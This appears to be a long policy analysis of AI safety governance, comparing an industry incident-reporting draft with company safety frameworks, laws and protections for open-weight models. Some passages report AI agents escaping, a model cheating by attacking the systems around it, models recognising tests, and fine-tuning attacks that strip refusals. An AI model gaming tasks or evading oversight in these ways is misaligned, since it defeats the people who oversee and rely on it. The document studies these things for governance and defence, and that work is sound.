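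Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to keep relevant records anyway, so SAFE's rules on evidence may add less risk than the reports themselves. In the initial report, a company would give its own account of what went wrong within four business days, probably before it had finished investigating, and many lawyers would advise it to say as little as possible.

The Alliance cannot solve this problem alone. Members could promise not to use one another's reports in court, but the promise would not bind regulators or outside victims. Even the aviation waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties and does not stop an injured passenger from suing. Governments would have to agree to give AI companies similar protection from penalties. Flores thinks lawmakers would be hard to persuade after a summer in which AI agents escaped.

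Flores also points out that air traffic controllers can see many violations on radar even if the pilot doesn't report them, whereas outsiders often can't see what an AI agent has done. He asks what SAFE can offer if it depends on companies to volunteer the evidence. Accascina replies that it would offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all". That fairly defends starting with a voluntary scheme, but a record of only what companies choose to report would be a poor measure of how often agents fail.

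### Whether companies will share anyway

The Alliance is counting on security companies' habit of exchanging threat intelligence, such as the addresses of servers that attackers use or samples of new malware. NVIDIA argues that such sharing strengthens everyone's defences. Julien Soriano, one of its security executives, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

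He was speaking in the week the Alliance published the draft, before anyone had to file a report. In the habit he describes, a company that shares an attacker's address is usually a victim or a bystander and loses little by helping others, whereas under SAFE a company would often have to report harm that its own agent had caused. Even so, the US Congress passed a law in 2015 that shielded companies from some lawsuits over ordinary threat sharing.

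The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body or other designated authority after a qualifying incident, usually within a set time. Information sharing covers matters such as exploitable flaws in models. In a later issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) cautions that overly broad mandatory reporting could discourage companies from volunteering early warnings.

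SAFE combines voluntary membership with deadlines. If companies had to file a formal report and preserve many records for every near miss, engineers might call fewer events near misses. This concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting rules. Allowing short, informal reports of near misses and keeping the strict deadlines for incidents that affect outsiders would reduce the problem.

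The experience of independent researchers also weakens the Alliance's argument. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many researchers do not report the flaws they discover in AI systems because they lack legal protection and a good way to distribute their findings. Others tell only one developer, even when the flaw affects several. These researchers look for flaws by choice and have no product to protect. If legal risk keeps them quiet, it will probably deter companies with more to lose. The problem would also affect SAFE directly, because it invites independent researchers to take part.

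Longpre and Appel propose a standard report form, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, and a coordination centre that passes each report to every affected company. Some of this already exists in FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of a system for reporting flaws and incidents, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI's developers tested their ideas with hundreds of people who look for weaknesses in AI systems at the hacker conference DEF CON, and consulted the companies that would receive the reports. SAFE could use parts of this design, although better software would not remove the legal risk.

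*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on experience in fields such as nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals, and concludes that incident reporting could be an important way to manage AI risks. Tests before release cannot anticipate every use of a general-purpose model, so some dangers become visible only afterwards. These points support having a reporting system for AI, but they do not show that a voluntary one without legal protection would receive enough reports.

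Careful companies have one selfish reason to want public data. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, told Basu in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. He credits some of the public's trust in flying to per-mile safety figures. SAFE would similarly need to measure incidents against use. If one company reported 20 incidents in ten million agent sessions and another reported five in one million, the first would have four times as many incidents but less than half the rate. Readers who saw only the counts would blame the wrong company, which would give careful companies a reason to report less.

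### Status in December 2026

SAFE was still a draft when the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and the Open Secure AI Alliance listed the draft on its home page as a current request for comments. No revised text, opening date or first report appears to have been published by early December, so the exchange was probably not yet operating. Its reports would be confidential, so a private trial could have begun without public notice.

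The Alliance has not named any members that have agreed to meet the deadlines. The five companies that led the drafting could meet them now for their own agents, at least for public reports and notices to victims and customers, because none of those requires a working exchange.

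## How company safety frameworks work and where consortium pledges differ

SAFE would begin work after an agent had caused or nearly caused harm. A company safety framework applies earlier, while a developer is deciding how to train, protect and release a model. The best-known frameworks come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). All three frameworks set out similar steps for developers, and the consortia have counterparts for only some of those steps.

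### Naming the risks

A framework starts with a short list of dangers serious enough to delay a model. OpenAI includes dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its list covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Google adds harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

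Anthropic's framework covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and the automation of research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, regularly warns about them. The company deals with other risks through its usage policy and separate research.

The Alliance mainly addresses attacks on software and agents, so it shares one subject with OpenAI's and Google's lists and has less in common with Anthropic's. None of the consortia has a programme on biological weapons, which all three company frameworks cover.

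### Setting thresholds

The developer then sets capability thresholds. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A High model could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, while a Critical model could create new ones.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

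The threshold for automated research is harder to measure. It can be met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It can also be met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

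The consortia have no capability thresholds. The SAFE draft's reporting triggers are events, such as a break-in, so a model that could help someone make a weapon would not trigger a report until an agent had done something reportable.

### Testing the model

Developers test whether a model has reached a threshold by giving it hard tasks, usually with good tools and with its refusals weakened. Experts then judge what the results mean for a real attacker.

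Anthropic used to specify more of its tests in advance, but fixed tests went out of date and could miss new dangers, so it has moved towards written arguments that a model's risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably catch harmful behaviour. It also lists weaknesses in the case, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

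This approach is more flexible but harder for an outsider to check. Anyone can see whether a model scored above 50 percent on a test, but judging a long argument takes expertise and often confidential data.

The consortia offer testing software, such as Garak and PyRIT, that mostly measures how easily an attacker can get a model to misbehave. Company frameworks also depend on tests of how much harm the model could do if it complied with the attacker. No consortium requires members to run either kind of test.

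### Matching protection to the result

For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current "ASL-3" standard. These include classifiers (small models that screen requests and answers for dangerous material), access limits, payments to outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security controls against theft.

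Companies often describe the security of their model weights on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2 should stop most opportunistic attackers, and level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google now asks for "Security Level 2+" against misuse, which supplements level 2 with measures against insiders and well-funded groups. Anthropic thinks the whole industry would probably need something close to level 4 once AI can automate research, but does not promise to reach it alone.

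The consortia have most to offer in tools for monitoring and containing AI agents. Anthropic, for example, plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own models. Uber's ADR does something similar for coding agents, and OpenShell could contain an agent during a test. A company's safety framework can require the company to use such tools.

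### Deciding whether to go ahead

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's safety framework, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

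The board and the trust must approve the assessment themselves if it depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose much the same risk. The extra approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that a rival would cause the harm anyway.

Anthropic promises to delay development or release in only two situations. In one, it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research, but it cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. In the other, every competitor with such a model has strong protections, but Anthropic's are weaker. It may also choose to pause at any other time.

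OpenAI will not release a model it rates High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs adequate safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders decide. Google also relies on internal judgement, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework's new governance section as thin.

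No consortium makes this kind of decision for its members.

### Publishing and revising

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The company may remove trade secrets, private information and details that would help an attacker from the public version, but must disclose the removals. At least 200 employees see the full version and can object if the public one is misleading. OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards, with each major release.

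Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. A dated goal like this is easier to check than most statements from the consortia, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

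Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, though Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust. Anthropic also publishes each version with a list of changes. The Alliance did better on one point by asking for public comments on SAFE before adopting it, since outsiders usually see a company framework only after the company has decided what to put in it.

The table compares the three frameworks with the Alliance, the consortium that comes closest to setting rules.

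| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Nobody yet; participants if SAFE takes effect |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | Mainly attacks on software and agents |
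| Trigger | Capability threshold | High or Critical capability | Capability level | Incident or near miss (SAFE draft) |
| Required action | Keep up protections and publish Risk Reports; delay in limited cases | Adequate safeguards before release, and during development if Critical | Plan and apply protections | Report and keep evidence (SAFE draft) |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies | Each member |
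| Outside check | Reviewers for some Risk Reports; embedded evaluators | Embedded assessors | Outside experts where Google thinks it appropriate or a rule requires it | None for members' models |
| Penalty | None in the framework | None in the framework | None in the framework | None published |

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

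A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

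Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the user opened a file. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because it shows the model doing what the definition describes.

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an outside check titled *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both Astra models took over this one without help in every run they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The institute considers OpenAI's Critical rating justified for both Astra models.

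The models had some advantages that a real attacker might lack. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The results support OpenAI's rating, but they cannot have been its published basis because the institute published them three months after Astra's release.

The Critical rating meant OpenAI had to guard against misuse of Astra and unauthorised actions by it, even while the model was still inside the company. Version 2 of the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed a large training run for future versions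 until 28 August. It is hard to tell from outside whether this amounted to the halt the framework describes.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra on its own still failed to refuse about one request in 12, OpenAI added filters, closer monitoring of risky accounts and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

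Another test, which resembled the Hugging Face break-in, gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after a well-known failure, so it gives less assurance about failures nobody has thought of.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's published terms would have required none of this if OpenAI had been a member. OpenAI could have contributed a scanner, skipped the tests and released Astra without delay. SAFE, if it had been in force, would have applied only after an incident or near miss. The Alliance's tools could still help other companies defend themselves, which OpenAI's framework does not do.

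### Alliance members with frameworks of their own

Joining the Alliance does not prevent a company from having a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one. Four of them are in the Alliance:

- **Microsoft** has a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.
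- **Amazon** has a Frontier Model Safety Framework, with thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
- **NVIDIA** has a Frontier AI Risk Assessment, which takes into account a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts.
- **SpaceXAI** has the framework of xAI, as the business was called before it became part of SpaceX. The August 2025 version set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons.

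NAVER, whose cloud business belongs to the Nemotron Coalition, is also on METR's list. So are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all helped found CoSAI. Companies with frameworks and companies in consortia therefore overlap more than the rivalry over open weights suggests.

Most of the Alliance's members don't train frontier models, so they don't need a framework. Mistral does train large models and publish many of their weights, but METR's list does not include it.

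The Alliance could ask every member that trains advanced models to publish a framework and follow it. This would require little extra work from the four companies above because each already has one.

### Companies as judges of their own rules

The main weakness of company frameworks is that companies judge their own compliance and revise their own rules. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of other tests, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

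Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily and gave a reasonable explanation, that rushing had made the tests worse. A regulator might have accepted that explanation too, but in this case Anthropic was judging its own conduct.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, so that it no longer required protection against theft by the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections to a new model. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger. That may be right, but the timing was convenient because the change made the standard easier to meet.

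The largest loosening came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped this as a general promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

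Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, because one company's pause does not remove the danger from its competitors' models. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision had a similar clause, which allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. The revision also removed persuasion from OpenAI's tracked risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the changes as a sharper focus, with stronger requirements for reducing the remaining risks.

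Companies have also tightened their rules. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports, in April it let its trust demand outside reviews, and in July it committed to disclosing redactions. Google raised its security standard. On balance, Anthropic now promises to disclose more about its decisions, but it promises less about what those decisions will be.

Anthropic's research threshold recently tested the company's willingness to rule against itself. In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition so that AI would not meet the threshold merely by preventing progress from slowing. Four months later, it announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, although a sceptic might have expected it to use the new wording to avoid doing so for years.

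*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the determination rests on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. In a report on its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says the model has probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the rules require an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and it is unclear whether a forecast about future models counts.

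### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had decided it needed a higher standard than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

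*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

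These steps show that a company can slow down even when its published rules do not clearly require it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

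The two judgements measure different effects, since a six-week delay may cost Anthropic a good deal while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. The delay was also voluntary, so Anthropic was free to end it. No consortium has announced anything comparable.

### Outside assessors

Companies have begun to let outsiders check some of their judgements. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report, using a private version of the report and other confidential data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The publication of that disagreement suggests that Anthropic did not control the review.

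Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. This protects trade secrets while still letting readers know if something important is missing.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

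Assessors inside a company can see problems that would never appear in a published report, such as a warning that managers ignored. But they depend on the company for access, which it could decline to renew after a critical report. Anthropic's policy reduces a related conflict of interest by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* promises less, saying that the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

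The Alliance has no equivalent for its members' models. Anyone can download and test a model that a member has published, but they cannot see what its developer knew before releasing it.

### What the law now requires

Some parts of company frameworks are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

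A company can break a promise in its voluntary safety framework without violating SB 53, because the law's penalties apply to the framework the company adopts under it, which may be less ambitious. Anthropic, for example, deals with SB 53 in a separate document. It also uses the term "catastrophic risk" more loosely than the law does, to mean the most severe harms. SB 53 defines the term with numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident.

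The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations could do so. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. These duties began in August 2025. The Next Web reported that the European Commission gained the power a year later to inspect models, restrict sales and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

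Companies can show that they comply by following an EU code of practice, which requires a written safety framework. Mistral has signed the code, so it has to write one, although it is not on METR's list. The code may also have led OpenAI to restore harmful manipulation, a risk it had dropped. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, sets risk levels for the same four risks as the code: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

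These laws apply to large developers whether or not they join a consortium. An Alliance member that trains a large enough model could face a fine for failing to report an incident to California, even though SAFE would impose none. The laws don't cover most members because they only use other companies' models.

The American rules could still change. In November, Washington was debating whether federal law should override state AI laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules in most areas.

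### The closed-model companies' own groups

The leading closed-model developers also have a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards, and its members have agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Its work is closer to the content of company frameworks than the Alliance's is, but the Forum doesn't decide whether a member may release a model. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum and the Alliance.

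The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) could have more influence. OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because such tests need expensive computers and skilled staff.

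Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

SAFA would start without most of this. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set it up without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Unless a law required membership, a developer that disliked SAFA's standards could stay out, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed out of the Alliance.

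Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few companies writing them for everyone. Expensive tests could keep smaller rivals out of the market, and a body run by closed-model companies might set conditions that no open-weight model could meet. But SAFA would require more of its founders than any existing consortium requires of its members if it made their releases depend on tests they did not control.

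## What still protects a model after its weights are released

A standards body could exclude open-weight models without mentioning them by requiring developers to monitor how people use a model and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The developer of a closed model can do both, but once weights are public, the developer sees only the use that passes through its own service and can't stop anyone who has a copy from using it.

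Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even by accident, for example when a company trains a model on its own documents. Users can also leave out filters and sandboxes, so the developer has to build protection into the weights, withhold them, or rely on the law.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained to refuse a question may still have the answer in its weights, and further training can bring it back. If the developer removes the relevant material from the data before the model is first trained, there is much less to recover.

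O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology. Their software searched each training document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the more than 90 percent of documents that had few or none of them. The strictest version discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a small language model read some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

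The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on these questions but about as well on unrelated subjects.

Next, the researchers tried to undo the filtering by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models given the best available protections after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles did not weaken the filtering but quickly undid one of the rival protections.

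The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look up what its model never learned. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for attitudes, such as a willingness to write abuse.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the protection in O'Brien's models would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material, and note that the biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

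Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the filtered material is easier to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, as chatbots learn from text. The team trained such models at five sizes, with and without proteins from viruses. The largest model predicted the effects of mutations better than the smallest. The filtered models got 99 percent of that improvement for nonviral proteins, but only about a third of it for viral ones. However, training the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its performance for $80 or less. Filtering protects best when the missing material is scarce, but much biological data is in public databases.

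Partial filtering of training data may achieve very little. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the larger gpt-oss model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without those cuts.

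Stricter data filters risk discarding useful science. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by filtering individual tokens, since an otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous lines. Maiwald and colleagues instead describe steering dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model during training and deleting that part before release. The developer could keep a complete version for users it trusts.

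### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because programmers need many of the same skills to repair software. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer whose Kimi K3 set off the summer's dispute over open weights, tried anyway with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81 percent and an unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored only 33 percent.

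The filtering made the model fail about twice as often. Without it, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next, and the filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, probably because general progress in programming and working through long tasks also helps a model attack software.

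The base model may be another reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could limit what the model learned afterwards but not remove what the base had already learned. The 81 percent figure also applies to the model as Moonshot made it, not to a copy retrained on hacking material.

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that raise the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. This standard moves, because each new model from a competitor raises the limit and lets Moonshot release something stronger. The company may also have had a legal motive, since China had proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware the week before. Even so, Moonshot published a before-and-after measurement that shows how modest its protection is, which is more useful to outsiders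 than a general assurance that a model is safe.

### Testing the model at its worst

Developers often test an open model by measuring how reliably it refuses harmful requests, but this doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who removes the refusals first. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI instead tried to build the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make.

Wallace and colleagues assumed this attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, which reduced its refusal rate almost to zero and left its general abilities about the same. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

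The team compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse on the others and in cybersecurity. On separate biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model from China.

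OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also examined whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology, and found that another open model was about as good on most tests. This finding is more convincing because OpenAI had not retrained the competing models, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead.

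This test is the most useful pre-release protection because it can give a developer a reason not to publish. But it measures only what attackers could do with 2025 methods. As training methods and harnesses improve, people can apply the new ones to old weights. A closed-model developer can repeat the test each year and withdraw a model that fails, but OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss.

Comparing a model with others already available also allows risk to build up in small steps. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores four points higher than the one before, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they add 20 points.

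Few developers can afford to attack their own model on this scale. A consortium could share the cost, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's members already have some of the testing software. They would need strict security, because the test produces a version of the model retrained for harmful use. OpenAI did not release its retrained versions.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. One method simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights until the refusals still work after it. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing whenever the model starts to deal with a dangerous subject.

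Developers of tamper-resistant protections have often reported that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same kinds of protection, the best usually last only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test to make the claims comparable. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 open-weight models, five of which had special protections. For each combination of model and tampering method, it searched through 40 settings, as a patient attacker might, and rejected any result that lowered the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth.

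An automated judge then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving more points to specific and convincing answers. Every model, including the five protected ones, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

A convincing answer may still be wrong, so the score doesn't measure how much help an attacker would get. The 21 models were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters. But a developer who wants to rely on tamper resistance has to show that it works, and TamperBench gives little reason to expect that it will.

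These methods may be more useful when combined with filtering. Filtering's main gap was that models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made filtered models less able to do this, but an attack that combined retraining with such prompts still defeated every defence they tried.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights, which gives it time to watch for misuse, fix faults and, if necessary, cancel the release. Moonshot did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model was already available as a service when Moonshot made its announcement on 24 October, and the company promised the weights by 4 November (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

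Eleven days is enough to find obvious faults but not to repeat OpenAI's worst-case test, which outsiders could not have run through an ordinary service anyway. Maier points out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures until it released the weights. A better arrangement would give independent testers the weights early, under strict security, and let their findings delay the release.

Waiting longer to release a model's weights can reduce the risk the release adds. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when its main model was already Grok 4. By then, Grok 2.5 added little to what attackers could get elsewhere, and defenders had had time to adjust.

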